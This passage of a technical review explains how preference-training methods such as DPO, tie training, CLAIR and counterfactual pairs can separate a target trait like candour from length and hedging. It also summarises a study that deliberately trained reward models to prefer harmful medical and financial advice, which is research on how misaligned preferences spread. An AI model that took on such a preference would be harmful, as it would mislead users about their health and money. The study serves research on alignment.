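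DPO shortened answers from both starting models. This fits the Instruct model's training data, in which chosen answers were slightly shorter than rejected ones, averaging 357 tokens against 366. But the fine-tuned model also wrote shorter answers after DPO, even though its chosen answers were longer than its rejected ones, at 269 tokens against 235. Before preference training, that model averaged 1,254 tokens per Arena-Hard answer, perhaps because it often failed to stop, and almost any training on complete answers of ordinary length might have shortened its output. A developer can't predict whether DPO will lengthen answers from the loss and the labels alone.

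For their 2026 comparison, Huang and colleagues mostly reused models that Meng and colleagues had trained in 2024, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. The results are therefore weak evidence of how these losses would affect current, much stronger models.

### What the labels leave open

R-DPO requires the developer to choose the size of the length correction. BA-DPO is designed to learn it instead, and replaces R-DPO's length term with $\theta(\delta_w-\delta_l)$. Here $\delta$ is 1 if an answer has a named feature, such as being much longer than the other answer, and 0 if it doesn't. $\theta$ is the strength of the annotators' bias towards that feature.

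Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels cannot determine this strength when the annotators share the bias. Xu and colleagues proved a similar result for a judge's length bias in evaluation. BA-DPO avoids the problem by starting with $\theta=0$ and a copy of the reference model, or by letting the developer set how often the feature should appear. The researchers describe this choice as normative.

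To test BA-DPO on a known bias, researchers added a signature to every answer in UltraFeedback and simulated annotators who tended to favour certain names. DPO raised the share of favoured names from about 50% to at least 96%, and BA-DPO removed 81–95% of that shift. But BA-DPO corrects only features that the developer specifies. When the researchers planted two biases and specified only one, the other remained in the model.

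Suppose the café developer's labels imply a 2-point lead for the chosen answer, which is more candid, more hedged and 100 tokens longer. R-DPO with $\alpha=0.01$ attributes 1 of those points to length, because she chose that value of $\alpha$. If length had no effect on the judge's choice, she has discarded half of the evidence for candour and hedging. If only length affected it, the remaining point is spurious, but training will still use it to reward candour and hedging.

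Even if she picked exactly the right $\alpha$, the loss could not divide the remaining point between candour and hedging. A model that adds "I might be wrong" to a short, flattering answer could fit the labels as well as one that mentions the lease. SamPO, LD-DPO and SimPO have the same limitation, and so does balancing the data by length, as Singhal and colleagues did. She could add hedging as a second feature in BA-DPO, but would then have to decide how much hedging is appropriate. To learn from the labels which trait the judge rewarded, she needs pairs in which the more candid answer is not also the more hedged one.

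## Building preference pairs that separate a trait from style

If the existing labels can't separate candour from hedging or length, the café developer can change the pairs rather than the training loss. She could add pairs in which both answers are equally candid, or write pairs that differ in little besides candour. She could also keep only a subset of her existing pairs in which style doesn't predict the winner. All of these methods require recognising equal candour in answers that look different, which is harder than measuring length.

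### Why a tie with contradictory labels teaches something

A *tie* is a pair of answers that are equally good on the target trait but differ in style. For example, two café answers might give the same warnings about the lease and the five months of money, one in 80 words and the other in 160. In *tie training*, the developer either adds the pair twice, with each answer chosen once, or adds it once and picks the winner at random.

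Giving the two copies of a pair opposite labels trains the model to score the answers equally, because a gap in scores raises the logistic loss on one copy more than it lowers the loss on the other. If the model scores the long answer one point higher, the loss is 0.31 on the copy where the long answer wins and 1.31 on the other, an average of 0.81. If the scores were equal, both losses would be 0.69. Because the answers are equally candid, training can close the gap only by reducing the weight on length or some other difference in style.

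Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, argue that preference pairs need to separate a trait from style even when the labels are perfect. They claim that DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) make a model sensitive to every feature that correlates with true value in training, however much data there is. The proof, in a conference paper by Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, assumes that an answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features and that the score differences stay small.

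With two features, their result reduces to a pair of equations. Let $c$ be how much more candid the chosen answer is than the rejected one, and $s$ how much longer it is, in hundreds of words. The weights that DPO settles on, $w_c$ and $w_s$, satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[c^2]\,w_c+\mathbb{E}[cs]\,w_s=\tfrac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[c],\qquad \mathbb{E}[cs]\,w_c+\mathbb{E}[s^2]\,w_s=\tfrac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[s]$$

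These are the equations of a least-squares fit that tries to give every chosen answer the same lead, $2/\beta$.

Suppose the judge never makes a mistake. The chosen answer is more candid by one point in half of the pairs and by three points in the other half. Independently of that, it is 100 words longer in 75% of pairs and 100 words shorter in the rest. The averages are then $\mathbb{E}[c]=2$, $\mathbb{E}[c^2]=5$, $\mathbb{E}[s]=0.5$, $\mathbb{E}[s^2]=1$ and $\mathbb{E}[cs]=1$. Measuring the weights in units of $2/\beta$ gives

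$$5w_c+w_s=2,\qquad w_c+w_s=0.5$$

so $w_c=0.375$ and $w_s=0.125$. An extra 100 words earns a third as much as a point of candour, although length never decided a label. More pairs of the same kind would leave the averages, and so the weights, where they are.

In a tie, $c$ is zero, and balanced labels make $s$ average zero. Adding ties therefore changes only the $\mathbb{E}[s^2]$ term. Adding one tie with answers 100 words apart for each ordinary pair raises that term from 1 to 2.

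| Training data | Weight on candour | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| No ties | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| One tie per pair, 100 words apart | 0.389 | 0.056 |
| One tie per pair, 200 words apart | 0.396 | 0.021 |

Ties work better when the two responses differ more in length. The weight on candour also rises slightly, because length no longer accounts for part of candour's effect.

The forum post overstates the claim, though. Under the theorem, style gets a nonzero weight "generically", and one of the exceptions is familiar. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a score that depends only on candour, then DPO is fitting the correct model. Given unlimited data and an accurate measure of candour, it would recover the judge's score and give length no weight. In the example above, length gets a weight because a judge who never errs does not fit that model. In practice, a more important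 reason may be that length is much easier to detect than candour, so a model with a poor measure of candour can use length to compensate.

### Hotels and emojis

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to choose the better of two hotels for a traveller. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. The descriptions also included irrelevant details, such as the building's age, lobby size and number of employees. In the 5,000 training pairs, these details correlated almost perfectly with quality. The tests kept, removed or reversed that correlation.

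Ties made up 30% of the training data in the runs that used them. "High-contrast" ties gave one hotel, chosen at random, all the most attractive irrelevant details and the other all the least attractive. In "low-contrast" ties, the details followed the small remaining difference in quality.

| Training data | Correlation kept (%) | Removed (%) | Reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
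| Low-contrast ties | 91.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| High-contrast ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

The models trained with ties also had more training data, but that probably doesn't explain the improvement, since high-contrast ties did much better than the same number of low-contrast ties when the correlation was reversed. In a separate experiment on a small neural network, increasing the number of ordinary pairs from 2,000 to 128,000 left accuracy on reversed data at about 25%, while making a quarter of the pairs ties raised it to about 70%.

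In the hotel data, making 10% of the pairs ties raised accuracy on the reversed test by 11.4 points, about half the gain from making 50% of them ties.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) asked which ties to use when training on all of them is impractical. They trained a model without ties, then picked the ties on which its two scores differed most, since the model learns nothing from a tie it already scores equally. Training on 500 ties picked this way raised accuracy on reversed hotel data to 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 picked at random.

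Their second task deals more directly with style. In each pair, they labelled the safer answer the winner and usually gave it more emojis. To make a tie, they paired the safer answer with a copy of itself without emojis. On test pairs where the safer answer usually had fewer emojis, accuracy was 68.4% with 500 selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. The gain is smaller than in the hotel task, and nearly a third of the choices were still wrong even with selected ties.

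Both tasks measure whether a model picks the right option, not how it writes after training, which is what the café developer most needs to know. Thornley and colleagues list verbosity among the problems they still want to test on larger models and real data. Ties may help with length because a tie between a long answer and a short one directly counteracts the extra score that DPO's token sum can give the long one. But a model could also satisfy the tie by lowering the probability of a few particular phrases in the long answer.

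### Where the ties come from

The simplest source of ties is pairs that annotators judge equally good. Thornley and colleagues believe that some companies already collect these judgements but leave the ties out of training. Another option is to ask a model to vary an answer in many ways without changing its quality, then have people or another model check the result. Because the labels are balanced, a varied set of ties can also reduce the weight on features nobody thought to measure.

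A reader of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* objected that this requires knowing which answers are really equal. If annotators mistake looking good for being good, their ties will contain the same mistake. The reader suggested using slow, careful judgement to find the ties, and one of the researchers agreed that this would reduce only the errors that come from judging quickly. For the café developer, careful judgement might mean listing the risks in each answer before comparing them.

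Moya and colleagues report that the ties need not be exact. In their linear experiments, near-ties with small differences in quality still reduced the weight on irrelevant features. But they drew the differences in quality and style independently. With candour and length, the errors in judging ties would probably correlate with length, because an annotator who calls two answers equally candid is more likely to have missed a risk in the longer one.

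The two-feature example shows what could go wrong. Suppose that in every supposed tie, the answer with 100 extra words is also half a point more candid. With one such tie per ordinary pair, the equations become

$$5.25w_c+1.5w_s=2,\qquad 1.5w_c+2w_s=0.5$$

The weight on candour is 0.394, but the weight on length is now −0.045. Because the labels are balanced, the two answers must have similar scores, so the model offsets the extra candour by penalising length. The developer would then get a model that favours answers too short to explain the lease.

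Selecting ties by the size of the score difference could make this worse. In the hotel and emoji experiments, the pairs were constructed to be ties, so a large difference had to come from irrelevant features. In a pool collected from annotators, the pairs with the largest differences would include many that were never ties, so the developer would need to recheck the selected pairs by hand.

*Irrelevant-question ties* avoid having to judge quality. To train a reward model, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If neither answer is relevant, a bulleted list shouldn't make one better. But this mainly teaches the reward model to ignore style in irrelevant answers. It might still favour the longer of two relevant answers, which is the comparison that matters for the café.

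An alternative is to train on pairs in which the more candid answer is always the shorter one. Thornley and colleagues point out that this has no natural stopping point, so too many such pairs would make the model averse to length. The augmentation that Bharadwaj and colleagues used has the same weakness. With exact ties, the loss is lowest when the weight on style is zero, so adding more ties does not push the weight below zero.

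### Revising the rejected answer

Ties reduce the weight on style, but a model still needs pairs with a preferred answer to learn the trait. Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), described by D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, builds these pairs without asking a judge to choose. A stronger model improves an answer from the model being trained, changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the chosen answer and the original becomes the rejected one.

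The CLAIR paper compares its method with other ways of making pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same 32,000 prompts. In the "judged" set, Llama wrote two answers and GPT-4 Turbo picked the better one. In the "stronger model" set, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer from scratch. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the CLAIR revisions, under instructions to improve clarity, correctness and engagement.

CLAIR's revisions were less minimal than the name suggests. The two answers in a CLAIR pair shared 43% of their distinct tokens on average, compared with 39% for two separate answers from Llama and 24% in the stronger-model set.

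The researchers trained with DPO and with variants of their own loss. One of these variants, APO-zero, raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, whereas DPO requires only that the gap between them grow. The table shows changes from the original model. MixEval-Hard is a set of difficult questions with known answers, and its two columns in the table use different sets of questions.

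| Pairs | Loss | MixEval-Hard, June | MixEval-Hard, August | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged | DPO | +4.0 | +5.2 | +5.0 | +341 |
| Judged | APO-zero | +4.7 | +5.4 | +5.5 | +484 |
| CLAIR | DPO | +0.6 | +5.1 | +2.7 | +966 |
| CLAIR | APO-zero | +7.7 | +6.0 | +5.1 | +520 |
| Stronger model | DPO | −5.0 | −3.1 | −2.9 | +597 |
| Stronger model | APO-zero | −1.7 | −4.9 | +0.9 | +243 |

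CLAIR with APO-zero had the highest MixEval-Hard scores, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute to the closer contrast between the answers. The comparison with the stronger-model set supports this, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers in both sets. Each score is from the best of 18 checkpoints on that set of questions, which biases all the scores upward. Averaged over all checkpoints, CLAIR with APO-zero still gained 2.9 points on the June questions, while training on the judged pairs produced almost no gain.

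The result is discouraging for separating a trait from length. DPO training on CLAIR pairs lengthened answers by almost three times as much as training on judged pairs, and produced a smaller length-controlled gain. An editor told to make an answer clearer and more engaging will usually add words. In the published example, the revision corrects a count of restaurants but also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. When two answers are otherwise similar, a consistent difference in length may be one of the easiest things for DPO to learn.

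D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that the reviser could be told not to increase length. The café developer could ask it to replace "there are legal factors to consider" with the sentence about personal liability, cut a sentence of padding to make room, and leave every hedge in place. She should also have the same model lightly rewrite the rejected answer so that both answers carry traces of its phrasing, as with RATE.

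Another way to avoid a judge is to always prefer the larger model's answer, as in the delta learning study. GPT-4o's labels led to longer answers there, which suggests that the judge added a preference for length that model size alone did not. But the losses in CLAIR's stronger-model set show that preferring the stronger model's answer isn't safe in general. The rule also has no obvious equivalent for candour, since a larger model isn't necessarily more candid.

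### Counterfactual pairs that hold length or content fixed

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, used rewritten answers to correct a reward model's bias toward longer answers. They sampled 50,000 preference pairs in which the chosen answer was clearly longer, then had GPT-4o mini make two kinds of rewrite. The first kind kept an answer's content but changed its length to match the other answer in the pair. The second kept the length but made the content worse, for example by removing details.

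The first kind tests for length bias. Suppose a reward model prefers a long café answer A to a short answer B. If it switches to B once A is cut to B's length, the original preference may have come from length. A pair counted as length-biased when more than half of its rewrites reversed the preference, which happened for 47% of the pairs.

They then trained reward models on two kinds of comparisons built from these biased pairs. The shortened A should lose to B, and the original A should beat the version of A with worse content. Within each comparison, the answers have similar lengths, so length can't predict the winner. The final dataset had about 412,000 comparisons.

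To test the models, the researchers selected pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The original reward model matched the human choice on only 24.9% of them. After full retraining on the new comparisons, it matched on 49.3%, which is about chance. Its average on RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, but its score on the benchmark's ordinary chat questions fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. The retrained model no longer favoured long answers, but these results give little evidence that it learned to recognise good ones.

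Training a language model with the corrected reward model worked much better than expected from these scores. Kim and colleagues used each reward model to train the same 3B model by reinforcement learning, then compared each trained model's answers with those of Llama-2-7B-chat.

| Reward model used in training | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 25.7 | 17.0 | 2,061 |
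| Original | 28.5 | 19.0 | 2,048 |
| ODIN, an earlier correction | 11.3 | 12.2 | 1,026 |
| Retrained on counterfactual pairs | 32.6 | 37.2 | 1,118 |

The length-controlled win rate nearly doubled compared with the original reward model, but that figure depends on a regression that adjusts for the much shorter answers. The raw win rate is more convincing because it rose four points while the answers became 45% shorter. Brevity alone can't explain the improvement, since ODIN's answers were just as short and lost far more often.

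The method assumes that length can be changed without changing content, and that an automatic check can tell when a rewrite has lost content. If shortening A removed the sentence about personal liability, the reward model would be right to switch to B, and Kim and colleagues would wrongly count the switch as length bias. Also, in the two lessons as they describe them, the rewritten answer always loses, so a reward model could do well by learning to recognise GPT-4o mini's edits.

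Their pairs give more control than those of response-conditioned modelling, an earlier approach to length bias whose pairs they describe as randomised or loosely controlled. This control requires about 19 rewrites for every original pair.

### An audit of 1,000 candour pairs

Before paying for any of this, the café developer can check how badly style and candour are confounded in her existing data. Suppose she has 1,000 pairs that an LLM judge labelled for candour. For each pair, she subtracts the rejected answer's word count from the chosen answer's, then does the same for hedges per 100 words.

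She should record both the average difference and the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has more, because either can look balanced when the other doesn't. If the chosen answer is 150 words longer in half of the pairs and 20 words shorter in the other half, the share is 50% but the average difference is 65 words. Even a small average difference matters, as Park and colleagues' dialogue data showed.

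Other features are easy to add. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text, and measures how many of an answer's words also appear in the question.

Suppose the chosen answer is longer in 70% of pairs. With 1,000 pairs, chance would rarely move that share more than about three points from 50%, so the imbalance is real. A rule that ignored candour and always picked the longer answer would match 70% of the labels. The table shows how length and hedging combine in this invented dataset, omitting ties for simplicity.

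| | Chosen answer hedges more | Chosen answer hedges less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer is longer | 490 | 210 | 700 |
| Chosen answer is shorter | 130 | 170 | 300 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

A share of 70% doesn't show that the judge was biased, because naming a risk makes an answer longer. She can take 100 of the 700 pairs, rewrite both answers to the same length with the same number of hedges, check that no risk was dropped, and have the judge compare them again in both orders. If 90 verdicts stay the same, the labels are mostly sound, but a model could still learn length from them. If 40 change, she has a labelling problem too, and should relabel the data before balancing it.

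Randomly discarding 400 of the pairs whose chosen answer is longer leaves 300 pairs with a longer chosen answer and 300 with a shorter one, so length no longer predicts which answer wins. But in about 340 of those 600 pairs (57%), the chosen answer would still hedge more than the rejected one.

To remove both signals, she has to balance opposite cells of the table, matching every pair whose chosen answer is longer and more hedged with one whose chosen answer is shorter and less hedged. That allows 170 pairs of each kind, and the other two cells allow 130 each. She again keeps 600 pairs, but now neither length nor hedging predicts which answer was chosen, alone or together. The sizes of the length and hedging differences should also match, as the length differences did when Singhal and colleagues balanced their data by length.

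Weighting the pairs wastes less data than discarding them. She could give each pair in the cell of 490 a weight of 0.67 and each pair in the cell of 170 a weight of 1.94, so that each cell counts as 330 pairs. The other two cells would get weights of 0.81 and 1.31 and count as 170 pairs each. By the usual formula for weighted samples, the result is about as informative as 818 equally weighted pairs. However, a wrong label in the cell of 170 would count almost twice.

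Discarding or weighting pairs corrects only for the style features the researcher measured. If the chosen answers also have a warmer tone or more headings, and she measured neither, the model can still learn those differences. To check the features she did count, she can train a simple classifier on all of them, without the text, and see how often it predicts the winner in held-out pairs. An accuracy well above 50% means that some combination of the counted features still predicts which answer was chosen.

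With a share as high as 70%, it would be better to rebuild many of the surplus pairs than to discard them. She could have a model revise both answers to a common length and hedging rate, then return to the dataset only the pairs where the judge still prefers the same answer. She could then add perhaps 100 ties, each pairing a short and a long answer that state the same risks and doubts, with the winner chosen at random. Ties that differ only in hedging are harder to write, because removing "the figures might be off" from the café answer also makes it less candid. For these, she should add or remove only hedges that give the user no information, such as a second "perhaps" in the same sentence.

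## Training experiments on single traits with length and hedging controlled

Only a few experiments train a model on one trait and also control or audit length or hedging. Puri and Prakash's experiment is the most similar to the café developer's rebuilt pairs, although it trains a preference for harmful advice instead of candour.

### Harmful advice matched for length and hedging

Puri and Prakash wanted to know whether a reward model trained to prefer harmful advice in one field would also prefer it in others. Each training pair has a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one, and the harmful answer is marked as chosen. In one example, a 27-year-old with $11,000 of credit card debt has a new employer that matches retirement contributions. The sound answer is to claim the full match first, and the harmful one is to ignore it until the debt is paid off.

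DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the harmful and sound answers in separate passes, because a model that writes both together may make them differ in style. The researchers set the length and amount of hedging for each batch independently of the label. They also kept plans and beliefs out of the users' questions, so a harmful answer could not win by agreeing with the user.

A third set of pairs served as a control. Both answers gave sound medical advice, and the more polite one was marked as chosen. The table shows averages per answer.

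| Training pairs | Tokens, chosen | Tokens, rejected | Hedge words, chosen | Hedge words, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 221.4 | 235.1 | 5.76 | 5.85 |
| Harmful financial advice | 201.8 | 222.7 | 4.40 | 4.53 |
| Polite medical advice | 138.5 | 107.2 | 6.05 | 4.43 |

They fine-tuned two Skywork reward models on 1,000 pairs of one kind, then tested them on 799 new pairs that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote across eight fields. The Llama-based model preferred none of the harmful answers before fine-tuning. It preferred 87.6% of them after fine-tuning on medical pairs and 97.6% after fine-tuning on financial pairs. (The paper also gives 95.5% for the financial model, but the figures for the eight fields average 97.6%.) The Qwen-based model preferred 91.5% after medical fine-tuning and 95.7% after financial fine-tuning.

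A preference for longer or more hedged answers can't explain this result, because the harmful training answers were 6–9% shorter and contained slightly fewer hedges. Park and colleagues found in dialogue data that even a 5% length gap can matter in DPO, so training could have created a preference for short answers. But that is unlikely to explain the result, because the harmful test answers were only 2.6% shorter than the sound ones.

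The pairs still differed in at least one other way. Puri and Prakash note that their harmful answers tend to be more reassuring, so the reward models may have learned to favor reassurance. The models also did not prefer harmful answers everywhere. On eight open-ended questions outside the advice fields, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer 16.9% of the time after medical training and 36.9% after financial training. It seems to have learned something narrower than a general preference for harm, but matching length and hedging does not show exactly what.

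### What the politeness control can show

After politeness training, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of the test pairs. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on 1,000 pairs does not by itself reverse a preference for sound advice. It also makes style a less likely explanation for the main result of 88%, because the control pairs had much larger imbalances in length and hedging but produced a far lower rate.

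The control can't isolate the effect of politeness. Its chosen answers were longer, more hedged and often less specific than the rejected ones. They also contained an exclamation mark in 41% of pairs, while the rejected answers never did. Any of these differences could have produced an effect that seemed to come from politeness.

Some evidence suggests that the model learned to prefer hedging during politeness training. Across the test pairs, the rank correlation between the difference in hedge words and the difference in reward rose from 0.07 before training to 0.26 after it. The harmful test answers contained more hedges than the sound ones (3.40 against 2.63), so such a preference may account for part of the 9.5%.

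However, the higher correlation does not necessarily mean that each hedge earned more reward. Before training, sound answers led by 37 points on average, with a standard deviation of 13.3. Politeness training shrank the lead to 3 points and the standard deviation to 2.3. If we treat the rank correlations as ordinary ones, a one-standard-deviation increase in hedging was associated with about 0.9 points before training and 0.6 after. Hedging may have gained influence mainly because the model's preference for sound advice weakened so much. A developer should therefore check how strongly the reward model still separates good answers from bad ones, and whether it responds to style.

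### Weaker effects from DPO on the same pairs

Puri and Prakash also trained the language models underlying the two reward models on the harmful pairs. One version used DPO and the other used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the chosen answers and ignores the rejected ones. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which each model preferred the harmful answer.

| Model | Training pairs | Before training | Supervised | DPO | Reward model |
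|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical | 24.8 | 54.2 | 66.8 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Financial | 24.8 | 56.1 | 71.2 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Medical | 22.5 | 46.3 | 30.0 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Financial | 22.5 | 47.4 | 30.9 | 95.7 |

A language model counts as preferring the harmful answer if it gives that answer a higher average log-probability per token than the other answer. DPO instead trains on the total change in log-probability from the reference model, so it can make an answer much more likely and still leave it less likely than the other one. Some of the gap between DPO and the reward models may therefore come from how preference was measured.

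The models' written answers are more informative. On the same eight open-ended questions, a GPT-4.1 mini judge rated 1.2–8% of the supervised models' answers as misaligned, but none of the 800 answers from the DPO models. These questions did not ask for medical or financial advice, so the DPO models might still have given harmful advice in those fields. The café developer can't assume that a large change in a reward model's preferences means a similar change in what a DPO-trained model writes.

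### Shortening the training answers also removed hedges

A developer could try to control length by shortening long training answers. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, tested this while training Qwen3.8-27B to write short, plain Korean instead of long answers full of lists. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, not DPO, so they show how the form of a training answer affects a model but not how a chosen and a rejected answer affect it in combination.

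Han tested for a side effect with 8,139 ambiguous questions about social groups, where the right response is that the text doesn't contain the answer. The untrained model gave a definite answer to 18.6% of them. Han then trained the model three times on each of four kinds of answer to the same 519 prompts. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the model gave a definite answer.

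| Training answers | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Typical length of trained model's answers (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original long answers | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 | −1.53 | 1,300 |
| Original answers, truncated | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.87 | −0.49 | 1,300 |
| Short, rewritten in the new style | +1.34 | +0.46 | +0.65 | +0.82 | 75–150 |
| Short, with hedges kept | −0.64 | +1.71 | −2.52 | −0.48 | 195 |

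The form of the training answers matters. Training on the rewritten answers and training on the original long ones moved the model in opposite directions, with a mean difference of 2.34 points (95% interval 1.18 to 3.60). But two of the three style-trained models did not individually differ reliably from the untrained model.

To test whether length was the cause, Han truncated each original answer at a sentence boundary to match the length of its rewritten version. This kept the opening, which usually commits to an answer, and removed much of what came later. The share of answers with hedges fell from 51.5% to 23.5%, and the share with clarifying questions fell from 33.7% to 8.7%. A change in behaviour could therefore come from the loss of hedges and questions or from the shorter length. In the café example, truncation would first remove the closing admission that the figures might be off.

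Training on truncated answers also did not make the model write less. The training answers had roughly 150 characters, but the model's own answers still had about 1,300. This is probably because the untrained model would already have written similar openings, so only the stopping point in each example was new. Matching lengths in the training data therefore does not guarantee matching lengths in the trained model's answers.

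Han's fourth kind of answer was short but kept the hedges and clarifying questions. This time the model learned to be brief, but the three runs ranged from −2.52 to +1.71 points, far too wide a spread to show whether hedging made the difference. Hedging was also not the only feature that changed, since 15.2% of these answers ended with a question, against 3.1% of the rewritten ones. Han rightly concludes that the experiment doesn't identify which feature was responsible.

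### Assigning length reversed the conclusion of a regression

The second side effect concerned investment warnings, such as that customers may lose their principal or that deposit insurance doesn't apply. Han used a strict and a loose set of text patterns to measure how often answers included the warnings that Korean industry rules call for. By the strict patterns, the untrained model included 27.6% of them and the style-trained model included 6.1%.

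The style-trained model also wrote far less, so Han first ran a regression that adjusted for length. The adjusted estimate had the opposite sign, which suggested that style training made warnings more likely. Han rejected this estimate because length was an outcome of the training, the same problem that made the padded café model look harmful.

Han then told each model to write roughly 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters and compared models given the same instruction. A third model had additional training on answers that included the warnings. The table shows differences from the untrained model in percentage points. The first row comes from 48 prompts and the other rows from 192.

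| Assigned length | Style training, strict | Style training, loose | Warning training, strict | Warning training, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −22 | −22 | +67 | +59 |
| 100 characters | −1.0 | −2.0 | +61.5 | +59.7 |
| 200 characters | −0.3 | +0.7 | +76.5 | +70.7 |
| 400 characters | −3.3 | −5.1 | +82.1 | +71.2 |
| 800 characters | −4.4 | −5.3 | +81.9 | +71.7 |

At 100 and 200 characters, the loss from style training was indistinguishable from zero. At 400 and 800 characters, it was 3 to 5 points, roughly 15–24% of the original loss. Han takes this as evidence that brevity is enough to produce most of the loss, but not as proof that style training caused the loss through brevity.

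The gaps are also small partly because the untrained model gave few warnings once it had a length instruction. At 800 characters, the warning-trained model was 81.9 points ahead by the strict patterns. Its rate can't exceed 100%, so the untrained model's rate was at most 18.1%, and a loss of 4.4 points is at least 24% of the warnings the untrained model gave. That is a smaller loss than without assigned lengths, when more than three quarters of the warnings disappeared, but it is larger than "3 to 5 points" suggests.

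Warning training provides the clearest example here of a single trait persisting under a length control. At the 800-character setting, the warning-trained model gave far more warnings than the untrained model, even though its median answer was shorter (620 characters, compared with 1,062). The difference in length also shows that an instruction about length does not make lengths equal. Han compared models by assigned length, which at least avoids selecting answers by a length that the training had influenced.

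These results warrant caution for two reasons. Han could not confirm afterwards which model had produced each set of disclosure answers, because the test software recorded the model name it requested, not the one the server returned. The patterns also detect wording rather than meaning. The strict patterns detected 99% of the warnings that the loose patterns found in the warning-trained model's answers, but only 44% of those found in the style-trained model's answers.

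### A judge that preferred shorter answers

Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, tested DPO itself on a much smaller model, a 0.6B Qwen trained to write Chinese that sounds more like speech and less like a chatbot. The model wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts. An LLM judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, then compared pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 100 characters. It judged each pair twice, separately and with the order swapped, and Qian kept only the pairs on which the two judgements agreed.

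The judge chose the shorter answer in 68% of these pairs. The prompts asked for about 300 characters, but after DPO on 240 pairs the median answer was only 75 characters long. Qian reports that balancing answer lengths across the dataset as a whole did not help.

Qian next tried 90 pairs whose answers were within 30 characters of each other. After training, the model's answers were still much shorter than before. Qian attributes this to colloquial Chinese, which tends to be brief, so the model can't learn to be colloquial without also learning to be brief. The pairs also favored brevity, because the judge still preferred the shorter answer in 62% of its choices within that range. A model could learn to write shorter answers from many small differences in length, just as it can from a few large ones.

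The remedy was to add a supervised term to the loss. For one pair, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\,\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The added term contains the chosen answer's average log-probability per token, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. DPO trains the model only to produce a gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so the model can drift towards text unlike either. The added term rewards the model for keeping the chosen answers likely, which pulls the length of its own answers towards theirs.

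Qian's text and results table give different lengths for three of the runs:

| Training | Pairs | Median characters, table | Median characters, text | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 237 | | |
| DPO | 89 | 151 | | 83.3% |
| DPO | 240 | 75 | 75 | |
| DPO, lengths within 30 characters | 90 | 121 | 170 | |
| DPO with supervised term, $\lambda=0.3$ | 240 | 173 | 246 | |
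| DPO with supervised term, $\lambda=0.1$ | 240 | 156 | 213 | 77.1% |

The table is more reliable than the text because, according to its caption, the lengths were measured directly with identical generation settings. The text's figures are 37–42% higher in all three cases, which looks more like a difference in measurement method than a typing error. The runs rank in the same order in both sets of figures, so near-equal pairs did not fix the shortening, and the supervised term prevented the collapse.

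But the repair looks more complete in the text's figures than in the table's. The final model's answers are only 10% shorter than the untrained model's according to the text, but 34% shorter according to the table. The table's figure would make them about as long as the answers from the first DPO run, which had no supervised term. The larger weight gave slightly longer answers but lost most of the spoken style.

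The supervised term probably would not always lengthen answers. In Lu and colleagues' dialogue test, DPO with such a term produced much shorter answers than ordinary DPO. There, too, the term seems to have limited how far DPO changed the length of answers.

When the paired answers were closer in length, some of the judged improvement remained, about 80% for the first model and 69% for the final model. Among test pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 characters, their win rates were 76.5% and 68.8%. This is a weak control, since there were only about 16 such pairs per model and 100 characters is a large part of a 156-character answer. The same judge supplied the training labels and the final verdicts, and none of these comparisons held hedging fixed.

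*Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) describes training a model to imitate fictional characters and, as a similar precaution, discarding DPO pairs whose length ratio falls outside 0.6 to 1.5. Given Qian's result with near-equal pairs, this range seems unlikely to prevent a length bias, because the chosen answer could still be 40% longer in every pair.

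### When the two groups hardly differ in style

Matching answers on style also requires knowing which features to match. Research on *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, suggests that preference labels can carry information in features nobody would think to measure.

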